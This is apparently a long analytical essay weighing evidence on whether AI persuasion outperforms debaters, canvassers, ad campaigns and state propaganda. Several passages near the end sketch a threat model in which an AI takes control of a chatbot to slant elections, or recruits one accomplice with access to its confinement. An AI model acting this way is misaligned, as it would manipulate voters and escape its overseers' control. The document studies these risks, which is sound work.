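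Coaching was an attempt to help the humans catch up. Chess and Go players have learned from programs that beat them, so debaters might do the same. The researchers gave 43 of them a tool that showed how much each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters could also practise against the AI and read its instructions. After two four-hour sessions, they wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could easily be chance. Measured against the AI's results in the same study, the gap narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The table's figure of 4.6 for uncoached debaters instead uses the AI's average across three studies.)

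### Whether any individual beat the AI

A group average could hide one exceptional persuader, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments. They produced 318 estimates for 275 people, counting the coached debaters twice. The highest, from a coached debater, was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9.

This is strong evidence about the people who took part, but weaker evidence about the best persuader alive. A typical debater held only about 18 conversations in the first study, so a few lucky ones could make an average debater look gifted. The researchers corrected for this with a statistical model that pulled each person's score towards the group's average. The correction is sensible, but it would also make a prodigy with few conversations look more ordinary. Without it, three of the 318 scores were significantly above the AI's,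 fewer than the 16 or so that luck alone would have produced if every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI.

The researchers also estimated the probability that a new person from each group would beat the AI. The highest was 0.09 percent, for the selected laypeople. In a country of 50 million adults, the top tenth is 5 million people, and 0.09 percent of them is 4,500. That number is very rough because it comes from the far end of a fitted bell curve, where such curves are least reliable. Still, a probability close to zero doesn't rule out a few exceptional people who could beat the AI.

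The statistical model showed no detectable difference in skill between individual debaters, even between world champions and semi-finalists, so the researchers had to use the other groups to estimate the spread in skill. Elite debaters may be about equally persuasive, or a short typed chat with a stranger may give the best of them little chance to show their advantage. If the format is the reason, even the most persuasive person alive might score only slightly above the rest.

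### Donations and durability

The fourth experiment used real money because participants can change a questionnaire answer without giving anything up. Eighteen canvassers from the same firm and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI to use concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

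Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, and the canvassers increased them by 6.6. The AI's lead was 14.7 points, up from 10.8 in the June version that Clark reported. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave gave more. The ratio of the two effects, about three to one, is less certain than the lead because only 341 people had the neutral chat and the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points.

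In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people responded, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. For donations, the researchers offered a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months and detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

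The AI retained about a seventh of its original effect, and the humans perhaps a twentieth. This rules out the explanation that participants merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for months. But the AI's practical lead also becomes much smaller over time. It might be several points if the AI needs someone to act the same day, but it is very small if the AI needs them to stay loyal until next year, unless it can keep talking to them. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect.

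### Why the AI won

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, examined what makes AI persuasive. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain, with no human persuaders for comparison. The number of factual claims in a conversation mattered a great deal. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for just telling them to be as persuasive as possible.

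Models that appealed to the target's moral values were less persuasive than models given the plain instruction. So were models that used deep canvassing, a method in which the persuader draws out the target's own experiences. Giving a model personal information about its target added less than half a point. Training with ten times as much computing power added an estimated 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

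The models' facts were often wrong, and the most persuasive settings tended to be the least accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 percent to 62 percent. The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion, though, since telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive than the ordinary information prompt did. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested in 2025 that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders because it can produce information almost instantly.

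The 2026 experiments tested that explanation by slowing the AI down. The researchers made one version wait about as long as a debater before replying and write messages of about the same length. The length was hard to control, because models don't follow word limits closely. The researchers therefore set each model a new target every day, using the formula

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average message length, p is the share of the data already collected, and M is the model's average so far. Suppose the debaters average 51 words, 40 percent of the data is in, and the model has been averaging 60. The new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. If the model then averages 45 for the rest of the experiment, its overall average will be 51.

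Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. It made 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less. Their ratings of how enjoyable and understanding it was fell about half as much, and they found it more human.

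Across all the human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasive effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and humans. They don't know why claims work. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

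Liu and colleagues had proposed a different explanation for Claude's success in the quiz. They noticed that Claude used more words expressing certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", and that people tended to comply more when such words were used. That explanation doesn't apply to the newer experiments, in which the AI used fewer of these words than the humans and still outperformed them.

### Whether volume counts as superhuman skill

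The AI tied with humans when it was held to human limits, which makes it harder to say what it is superhuman at. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do but much faster, from a quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The AI in these experiments looks more like a speed superintelligence, because it made the sort of arguments a good debater makes, but many more of them.

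One answer is that producing so many relevant claims so quickly is itself a superhuman skill. Bostrom counts speed as a form of superintelligence because a fast enough mind can achieve things that a slow one can't. The person in the chat changes their mind by the same amount whether brilliance or volume persuades them. The AI also has to find 37 claims that fit the conversation and put them in order within moments, which takes more than fast typing. Clark calls the limits on speed and length "artificial constraints", and nobody who used such a system to win an argument would impose them.

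The other answer is that the AI is no better at persuasion than an expert and only writes faster. Some of its advantage came from the rules, which didn't let human persuaders paste in prepared text or start typing until their partner had replied. If pasting had been allowed, a debater with a good file of prepared paragraphs might have sent long messages within seconds. The gap might also be smaller in speech. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, so in the 95 seconds that a debater took to type 54 words, they could have said about 240. That is close to the AI's average of 294, and a talking AI can't go much faster than its listener can follow.

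The tie also doesn't prove that the AI is only as skilled as a debater. The slowed-down version still had instructions to focus on information, which suits long messages better than short ones. An AI trained to persuade in 50 words might have won. The debaters could also use their waiting time to think, but the AI didn't.

The first answer seems right for typed conversations, because the AI does produce more text there and does persuade people more. The second answer matters when someone uses the result to predict persuasion in other settings, because volume helps only if the target is willing to read it. A busy official who allows three sentences, or a guard told to keep conversations short, imposes much the same limits as the researchers did. In those cases, the evidence points to an AI about as persuasive as a very good debater, which is impressive but not superhuman.

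### What remains untested

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than the humans they tested. One reason to expect this is that all three can do things a debater in a chat window can't. A salesperson can choose which customers to spend time on and call them back next week. A negotiator can make an offer and threaten to walk away, so success depends partly on what each side has to trade. A politician can promise to do something about the target's problem. An AI might eventually do all of these things well, but winning an argument about policy is little evidence of whether it will.

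The persuaders and their targets were also strangers. Much real persuasion happens between people who know each other, and a friend's opinion may count for more than 37 facts from a stranger. An AI that people talk to every day might build up similar trust. But the quiz-takers in the study by Liu and colleagues became harder for Claude to persuade over just ten questions. They had money at stake and could sometimes tell when its advice was bad, whereas people taking an opinion survey have less reason to keep track of how reliable a persuader is.

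Nobody in the 2026 experiments spoke aloud or met face to face. Warmth and presence may well favour humans in a courtroom or a tense negotiation, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite some evidence against expecting a large advantage. In earlier studies, political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and adding sympathetic listening to video conversations made no difference.

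The stakes were also low, since giving away part of a £1 bonus is a real action but much less consequential than changing one's vote, emptying a savings account or breaking a rule at work. None of the participants had a strong reason to refuse, or had trained to do so. The AI's lead was larger among people who started out less favourable to the policy, at 8.7 points compared with 3.7 among those who were more favourable. That suggests it can do more than encourage people who half agree, although people who start lower on the scale also have more room to move up. How far these results carry over to ordinary life is a separate problem, which is clearest in real advertising and election campaigns.

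### Whether the best persuader in history can be a baseline

Some claims about superhuman persuasion compare AI with great historical figures. Linch's top tier, for instance, requires an AI to surpass people like Kissinger. Researchers can't run experiments on people who have died, so the comparison has to rely on what those people achieved. Their achievements also depended on luck, circumstance and the positions they held.

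Anyone who picks the best persuader in history by results will tend to pick someone who was lucky as well as good. Suppose that 1,000 equally skilled speakers each face ten crises, with an even chance of winning the public over each time. On average, about one of them will win all ten, since 1,000 × (1/2)^10 is roughly 1. Biographers would describe that person as a genius, even though the other 999 were just as skilled.

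Holding office can make a speaker more persuasive because people respond to who is speaking. Winston Churchill spent much of the 1930s warning about Germany, with limited success. After he became prime minister in 1940, his speeches became some of the most famous in the language. By then he had a government and an audience that needed to hear from him, and events had shown that he was right, but he probably wasn't a much better speaker than before.

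Circumstance can make an even larger difference. The Nazi party won 2.6 percent of the vote in Germany's May 1928 election and 37 percent in July 1932. Hitler was its leading speaker both times. What changed was mostly the conditions in Germany, above all the Depression, which put millions of Germans out of work.

There are two ways to fix the baseline, and both change what it means. One is to ask how an AI would do with the same office, allies and moment as the historical figure. That is the right question in principle, but it can't be answered without rerunning 1932 with a different speaker. The other is to use the best living persuader a test can find, by running a much larger version of the tournament with salespeople, politicians and preachers among the entrants. The result would be measurable, and an AI that beat the winner could fairly be called superhuman at the tournament's task,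 but that wouldn't show it was a better persuader than Churchill.

History's great persuaders changed the world, but much of their power came from their parties, armies and offices. An AI could be more persuasive than any of them and still lack these, so surpassing them in persuasion might not let it change the world as they did.

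## Advertising and political campaigns as the baseline

Advertising and political campaigns are a different kind of baseline from an individual person, because the quality of their messages is only one of their strengths. They can also pay to show a message to millions of people, repeat it for weeks, use data to choose their targets, and test several versions to find the best one. A campaign can therefore change more minds than a champion debater, even if nobody working on it could win a debate.

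An AI could outperform the advertising industry on persuasiveness per message, cost per customer or total customers won, without outperforming it on all three. Suppose an advert costs 1 cent per viewer, persuades 1 viewer in 1,000 to buy and reaches 10 million people. It wins 10,000 customers at $10 each. A chatbot that costs $3 per conversation, persuades 1 person in 10 and reaches 20,000 people wins 2,000 customers at $30 each. The chatbot is a hundred times as persuasive as the advert, but it costs three times as much per customer and wins a fifth as many customers.

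### How far adverts and campaigns move people

The best evidence on campaigns comes from field experiments, in which a campaign contacts randomly chosen voters during a real election and researchers compare them with voters it did not contact. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 American field experiments and added nine of their own. In the earlier experiments, contact during the last two months before a general election changed people's choice of candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800, which Kalla and Broockman treat as zero. Even the most optimistic reading of the data gives only about one voter in 175. Most of this evidence concerns letters, phone calls and doorstep visits, with less on television and online adverts.

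Kalla and Broockman think party loyalty explains this result. By the final weeks, voters have heard most of the arguments they care about, and the party label next to a candidate's name decides the vote for most of them. Consistent with this explanation, campaign contact moved votes by an average of 3.2 points on ballot measures, where people decide a policy directly and see no party label. The two sides' efforts are unlikely to have simply cancelled out, because the experiments chose voters at random and the opposing campaign had no way of knowing which ones to answer.

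*What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports nine original experiments on doorstep conversations by Working America, a national canvassing organisation. The average effect was zero. But in one state, the organisation ran experiments early in the campaign to find which kinds of voters were open to persuasion, then concentrated on them. This gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing targets by polling, experience and intuition. The gain came from the choice of voters, and an AI could match it only with similar data and experiments.

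Presidential adverts have small effects even on people who have just watched them. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 adverts from the 2016 American campaign on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. The control group watched an advert for car insurance. On average, the political adverts changed voting intentions by 0.7 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They had no large effect on Democrats, Republicans or independents, or on people in the closely fought states. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) showed adverts more than 1.1 million times in a field experiment and also found only a small effect on local vote shares.

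Many campaigns now test their adverts before paying to broadcast them. In 2018 and 2020, dozens of Democratic and other left-leaning organisations hired the technology company Swayable to test 617 video adverts in randomised surveys. The average advert moved voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Adverts were commonly 50% more or 50% less effective than the average. No general theory reliably predicted which adverts would work best, and features that seemed to help in 2018 didn't help in 2020.

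The value of testing can be estimated from these figures. If the true effects follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the expected effect of the best advert out of n is

best of n = μ + k × τ

where k depends only on n. It is about 1.16 for five adverts and 2.51 for a hundred. In the 2020 races below the presidency, μ was 1.2 points and τ was 0.5. The best of five adverts would therefore have an effect of about 1.2 + 1.16 × 0.5 = 1.8 points, and the best of a hundred about 2.5, if the tests identified it correctly. So an AI that writes adverts has to beat the winner of a campaign's tests, which is harder than beating its average advert. Campaigns can also use an AI to write the hundred versions, which would make the industry itself a stronger baseline.

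Commercial adverts also have small effects. In 2021, the economists Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman published a study of television advertising for 288 consumer brands. Their estimates imply that a typical brand that doubled its advertising would increase its sales by only about 1 percent. For more than 80 percent of the brands, an extra dollar of advertising brought in less than a dollar of profit.

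The average advert is so weak that an AI could beat it and still not be very persuasive. If campaign contact moves voters by 0.13 points, an AI ten times as effective moves them by only 1.3. Beating an advert also doesn't seem to require expert skill. Researchers quoted by Brewminate put the average effect of professional video adverts on policy opinions at about 4.5 points, while in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, randomly selected laypeople moved policy opinions by 4.7 points in a typed chat. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the participants and policies were different.

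### AI against the industry's messages

The most direct comparison with the industry's own writers is *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4, a model from 2023. Eight consultants from American political consulting firms wrote 18 messages of under 200 words, for and against statements about vaccine mandates, election rigging and deportation. GPT-4 wrote messages from the same instruction. In an experiment with 4,955 people, GPT-4's messages were more persuasive than the consultants' by 3.0 points when arguing for a statement and by 2.4 points when arguing against it.

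All eight consultants were Democrats, however, and GPT-4 was clearly ahead only on positions associated with the political right, such as the claim that American elections are rigged. The two were about equal on left-leaning positions, so the consultants may have been worse at arguing for things they didn't believe. The researchers also point out that consultants often work in teams for weeks or months, and may be more used to writing slogans and speeches than short essays. The study therefore compared GPT-4 with consultants who lacked most of their industry's resources.

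In a 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues tested conversations instead of written messages. Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talked with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in a national election. Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads* puts the American sample at roughly 2,300. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved potential Trump voters about four times as far as a typical advert would. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by around ten points.

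The largest shift was among 500 people who talked to chatbots about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, according to Scientific American. That fits Kalla and Broockman's explanation, since a ballot measure has no party label for voters to rely on. The chatbots were less persuasive when they didn't use evidence, and those supporting right-leaning candidates made many more inaccurate claims.

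In this study, Lin and colleagues compared their chatbots with adverts that other researchers had tested on other people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object that an advert's effect may not carry over from one group of participants and experimental setting to another. It is safer to randomly assign people to an advert or a chatbot within the same experiment.

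*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared AI chatbots with political videos and found that the chatbots were no more persuasive. In the first experiment, some participants talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported the policy. Both the chat and the video increased the share of people in favour by about 13 points, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. A second experiment compared a newer Claude model with short campaign adverts on three issues, and again the AI was no more persuasive.

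By August 2025, newer models had become more persuasive than video adverts. Chen, Kalla and Le tested four models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, on the same tuition question. Talking with an AI increased the share in favour by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video advert of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, the AI's effect was 13.6 points and the advert's about 5.9. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advert with a blank page, so the researchers estimated the advert's effect from their earlier study.

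Some of the AI's lead probably comes from the format. In the tuition experiment, a typical chat contained 614 words from the AI, about four times what a narrator can say in a minute. Simon notes that in the large British study of what makes AI persuasive, conversations were 41 to 52 percent more effective than single written messages, depending on the model. The AI's relative lead over the tuition video was 50 percent. A format advantage of that size could account for all of that lead, though a video differs from a written message. The format advantage would not account for all of the AI's larger lead on the minimum wage.

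The verdict also depends on which human message the AI has to beat, because their effects differ by a factor of about a hundred:

| Human message | Outcome | Effect, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign contact in the last two months of a general election | Choice of candidate | 0.13 |
| Presidential adverts, 2016 | Voting intention straight afterwards | 0.7 |
| Campaign contact about ballot measures | Vote on the measure | 3.2 |
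| Professional video adverts about policy | Opinion | 4.5 |
| Short video about college tuition for immigrants, 2025 | Share in favour straight afterwards | 13.5 |

An AI with an effect of 5 points would be about seven times as persuasive as a presidential advert but less than half as persuasive as the tuition video.

### How many people will talk to a political chatbot

All these experiments measure the effect on people who received the message. The average shift in a whole population is that effect multiplied by take-up, as in the bus-lane example.

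In the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect of a conversation with the AI was 12.9 points at first and 1.9 points when they asked participants again months later. If 1 percent of a population had such a conversation, the average shift across the whole population would be 0.01 × 12.9 = 0.129 points at first and 0.01 × 1.9 = 0.019 points months later.

One percent is close to the take-up researchers have measured. In 2025, Chen and colleagues bought adverts on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 102 typed at least one message and 73 typed at least two. The take-up was 1.2 or 0.9 percent, depending on whether a conversation requires one message or two.

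Campaigns have had similar results. Tadepalli reports that a few used chatbots to text voters before the American midterm elections of November 2026. In one campaign, 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those, or only two or three of every 1,000 targeted, stayed engaged for an hour or more.

Paid participants, by contrast, tend to keep talking once they start. In Hackenburg and Tappin's British study of 19 models, participants could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. The main obstacle outside the laboratory may therefore be getting people to start a conversation.

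People who accept an invitation may also be easier or harder to persuade than paid participants. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and concluded that people from Prolific, an online survey panel, were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those from the Meta adverts. If so, multiplying a laboratory effect by real-world take-up still overstates the average shift.

The result of 0.129 points happens to be almost the same as Kalla and Broockman's 0.13, but the two figures describe different groups. Theirs mostly measures the effect on voters whom a campaign reached, so it has to be multiplied by the share of the electorate reached to give the effect on the whole electorate. A campaign that reached half the voters would move the whole electorate by about 0.065 points.

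### Cost and total influence

A persuader with low take-up could still be the better choice if it were cheap enough. Chen and colleagues calculated

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one voter / effect on that voter

For the advert, the researchers started from the 5-point effect that remained weeks after the survey experiment. People pay less attention to adverts in real life, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of a survey effect would survive outside a survey. The median answer was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. The researchers used the lowest, which left an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one persuaded voter per 2,000 viewings. Political practitioners told them that showing an online video advert 1,000 times costs about $50, or 5 cents per viewing, so persuading one voter would cost about $100.

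For the chatbot, they assumed that the full 5-point effect would survive. Recruiting people through Meta adverts, without paying them to take part, cost $3.68 per conversation, or $3.68 / 0.05 = $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people $1 reduced the cost per persuaded voter to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific reduced it to $48. Simon cites these results as a sign that AI persuasion is now, at least in theory, "dirt cheap".

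The comparison depends heavily on the experts' answers. With the median answer of 14 percent, the advert's effect would be 0.7 points, and the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $100 to about $7. Adverts would then be roughly seven to ten times cheaper than the chatbot. They would be cheaper than all three chatbot methods if just over 2 percent of their survey effect survived. Chen and colleagues chose the lowest answer because field experiments in general elections find effects close to zero. But they didn't discount the chatbot's effect, so the claim that AI costs less per voter is weak.

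Running the model cost only about 5 cents of the $3.68 per conversation. Almost all the rest paid for people's attention, so cheaper computing would hardly reduce the total. A more persuasive model would help more, because doubling the effect on each person would halve the cost per persuaded voter.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how many votes each method could win in total. A month of video adverts on YouTube might reach 42 million people and win about 21,000 votes. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes. Showing the $1 offer to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 votes.

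The last figure favours AI only if the offer reaches three times as many people as the YouTube adverts. Per person who sees it, the offer moves opinion by about 0.009 × 5 = 0.045 points, roughly the same as the advert's 0.05. In this estimate, low take-up cancels out the chatbot's advantage, even though the calculation removes 99 percent of the advert's survey effect and none of the chatbot's.

### Whether the laboratory results carry over

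In the autumn of 2026, Linch, Tadepalli and Simon all looked for effects of AI persuasion outside experiments and found far less than the laboratory results would suggest.

Linch thinks experiments put AI at or above the level of a median professional, but ranks it between the median human and the median professional. This ranking, in which Linch is only moderately confident, gives more weight to an overall impression of AI's real-world effects than to the experiments. It also depends on a very broad definition of persuasion, which includes capturing attention, building relationships and inventing ideologies. Under that definition, a system could win every debate and still get a low rating because nobody chooses to listen to it.

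Tadepalli bases much of his argument on the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that spending. If the adverts had worked well, he would expect Republicans to have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a small one. Polls can be wrong by several points for reasons unrelated to advertising, and the Republicans might have done worse without the adverts. Most of the money also went on adverts rather than conversations, where AI performs best in experiments. The chatbot texts are a better test of conversational persuasion, but only a few campaigns used them.

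Several arguments suggest that real-world results so far understate what AI can do. The simplest is that organisations take time to adopt new tools. Tadepalli argues that every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to this technology, so someone should have used it successfully. But campaigns aren't very good at spending money on what works. For decades they have spent heavily on contacting voters in the last weeks before general elections, with an average effect of about zero. Their failure to make much use of chatbots is therefore only weak evidence that chatbots don't work.

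Experiments may also underestimate what a model can do. Linch cites GPT-4o, which scored at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test of written arguments but at the 98th when the Zurich researchers used it on the live Reddit forum, though the comparison is loose because the two percentiles measure different things. Chen, Kalla and Le provide better evidence from a second experiment in November 2025. When they told GPT-5 only to persuade, its effect was 20.4 points. When they told it to rely on information, which had been the most effective instruction in earlier research, its effect was 11.0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with the second instruction. Researchers who tried only one instruction could have badly underestimated one of the models.

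This reply works less well against the real-world evidence. Poor instructions might explain why a chatbot performs badly in a conversation, but not why 98 percent of voters ignore its texts. An AI might learn to write better opening messages, and a person could use the AI to lie about who is writing. Nobody has shown how much either would increase the response rate.

A small effect could also be real and still go unnoticed. Suppose AI conversations moved an election by 0.129 points, as in the take-up calculation. To detect this by comparing the votes of two equal groups, one exposed to the campaign and one not, each group would need about 1.15 million people. That follows from the standard formula for a difference between two shares near 50 percent:

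n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 / 0.00129)² ≈ 1,150,000

An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has no chance of detecting an effect this small. That also limits how much the reply can prove. An effect too small for anyone to detect might decide a very close election, but it isn't the overwhelming influence people mean by superhuman persuasion.

The last reply is that take-up is low only because campaigns have to start conversations with strangers. People already start conversations with chatbots to ask about the news, products and their own problems. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for the main chatbots in March 2025, and use has grown since. If 30 percent of a population discussed an election with a chatbot that favoured one side, and each conversation had an effect of 12.9 points, the average shift across the population would be 3.9 points, falling to about 0.6 points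 after several months.

A chatbot can also favour one side without arguing for it. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, describes an experiment in which an AI discreetly recommended one of two books. Sixty-eight percent of people chose the recommended book, compared with the 50 percent expected if the books were equally appealing. The experiment is closer to advertising than to debate, and participants were already using the AI for something else.

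This is the strongest reason to expect the gap between laboratory and real-world effects to narrow. It also gives an advantage to whoever controls a chatbot. The company that runs it can make it favour a candidate, and an AI that had gained control of it might be able to as well, but an ordinary campaign can't. Users who notice a slant can switch to a rival chatbot, so the owner has a reason to keep any slant subtle.

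Even if everyone paid attention to it, an AI might not persuade people much more than the best humans already do. Huxiu reports the view of Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist who studies AI persuasion, that human persuasion is closer to its ceiling than to its floor. People have studied rhetoric for thousands of years, so much of what works may already be known. That is a reasonable guess rather than a measurement. The AI's lead over champion debaters shows that the debaters hadn't reached the ceiling, at least in typed chats, but not how much further an AI could go.

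### What beating the industry would give an AI

Of the three ways to beat the industry, exceeding its total influence is the most informative about power. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. A shift of 0.129 percentage points would have been worth more than 7,000 votes there. An AI that could only out-argue a debater might not decide any elections, but one that could reliably produce larger shifts than this across a country could decide many.

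But an AI that could decide elections still wouldn't control the country. The winning candidate would hold the office, and could ignore the AI unless it had some further hold over them. Courts, legislatures and the next election would still limit what the winner could do. Opposing campaigns would also react, probably by using similar systems. The field experiments don't measure that reaction, because opponents couldn't tell which voters they needed to respond to.

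The industry's history is another reason for caution. Advertisers and campaigns have had large budgets and professional staff for about a century, yet the industry as a whole has never taken control of a country, partly because rival parties and brands pay for competing adverts. An AI with moderately more influence than any one of them would be the best campaigner, but it would still face many opponents. It would be much more dangerous if its influence exceeded that of all of them combined, but current evidence is very far from showing that any AI has reached that level.

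Low take-up matters much less to an AI that needs only one accomplice. Chen and colleagues spent about $264 on adverts and gift cards to find the 73 people who typed at least two messages. But they recruited from whoever happened to see an offer of a dollar, without selecting for access to the systems that confine an AI.

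## State propaganda as the baseline

Unlike a political campaign, a government that controls its country's media can stop its opponents from answering back. A propaganda apparatus is the set of institutions a state uses to shape what people believe, say and do. Besides spreading persuasive messages, the state may direct broadcasters, censor rivals, write the school curriculum, monitor what people say and punish them for it. It can keep people quiet, whatever they believe, by showing them that dissent is dangerous.

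An AI could therefore write better propaganda than any ministry and still have much less influence. The more of a state's influence comes from its messages, the closer writing skill would bring the AI to this baseline.

### Which of a state's powers are manipulation

Much of what a propaganda apparatus does isn't persuasion, so it isn't manipulation either. That work relies on other powers, and an AI would have to obtain most of them before using them.

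| Power | Is it manipulation? | What an AI would need first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasive messages | Yes, if they deceive people or bypass their judgement | An audience |
| Control of media | No, but it determines whose messages people receive | Ownership, legal authority or control of the computers |
| Censorship | Often, because hiding facts can deceive people | Power over every important channel |
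| Schooling | Sometimes, since lessons can inform or indoctrinate | Control of the curriculum, the teachers or the teaching software |
| Surveillance | No, but it helps to target messages and punishments | Access to private communications |
| Coercion | No, because it works by threats and force | Police, soldiers or other people who will act for it |
| Showing that dissent is dangerous | Only if the danger is false or exaggerated | The ability to punish people, or a convincing bluff |

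An AI might gain some of these powers through manipulation, for example by deceiving the owner of a television network. But the network's later influence wouldn't show how skilled the AI was, since a mediocre propagandist who inherited the same network would have much of that influence.

### Where propaganda had large effects

In April 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority took over the government and began a campaign to exterminate the Tutsi minority. At least 500,000 Tutsis had died by late July. RTLM, a popular radio station with close links to the extremists, encouraged listeners to take part in the killing. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates how much of the participation the station caused.

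A simple comparison of places with and without reception could mislead, because the station's founders may have put the transmitters where they expected support. Yanagizawa-Drott got around this problem by using Rwanda's hills, which may happen to block the signal to one village but not to another in the same district. He compared 1,065 villages, adjusting for their terrain and distance from the transmitter, and measured participation by how many people local courts later prosecuted.

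He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 percent of the total, to the broadcasts. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect. About 22,000 of the 51,000 were militia members, or 29 percent of all militia members prosecuted. Reception in their own villages accounted for about 6,000 of them, and reception in neighbouring villages for 16,000. The other 29,000 or so were civilians, about 7 percent of the civilians prosecuted. This pattern fits interviews with perpetrators, which suggest that RTLM persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

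The station did more than persuade. It told listeners that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that anyone who refused to help was an accomplice of the enemy. The army and militias did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed them. A listener might therefore have taken part out of fear or greed without feeling any differently about Tutsis. The same threats would have been much less credible from a station with no army behind it. The estimate also relies on predicted radio coverage because there are no records of who listened.

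The effect of controlling radio is easier to see in Germany because the stations changed hands. From 1929, the democratic government broadcast political news that favoured its own side and kept the Nazis off the air. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis took over the stations. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with better and worse reception. They estimate that without radio, the Nazis would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in September 1930 instead of about 18.2. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, the party won 43.9 percent, compared with an estimated 41.0 percent had there been no radio in those weeks.

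Both effects, 4.1 and 2.9 points, are many times the 0.13-point average effect of late campaign contact in American general elections. But the Nazis did not win a majority, even though they had the radio, Communist leaders were under arrest, and Social Democrat meetings were violently attacked. Nazi broadcasts also did not bring Hitler to office, since he gained control of the radio only after the president appointed him chancellor.

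The longest-lasting effect was among people who grew up under Nazi rule. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used national surveys from 1996 and 2006, and counted people as committed anti-Semites if they gave extreme answers to each of three questions about Jews. More than fifty years after the regime ended, Germans born in the 1930s were still 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet this definition than other Germans, of whom 3.6 percent did. By comparison, most of the effect of the AI conversations about British policy faded within months, although opinions about a policy and hatred of a group are very different outcomes.

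Voigtländer and Voth think schooling was probably more important than radio or cinema. Local differences in media exposure and in the strength of the Nazi party explained little of the variation in later attitudes. The evidence for schooling is indirect, though, because the Nazis changed schools across the whole country, which left no region to use as a control group.

### Where propaganda had little effect

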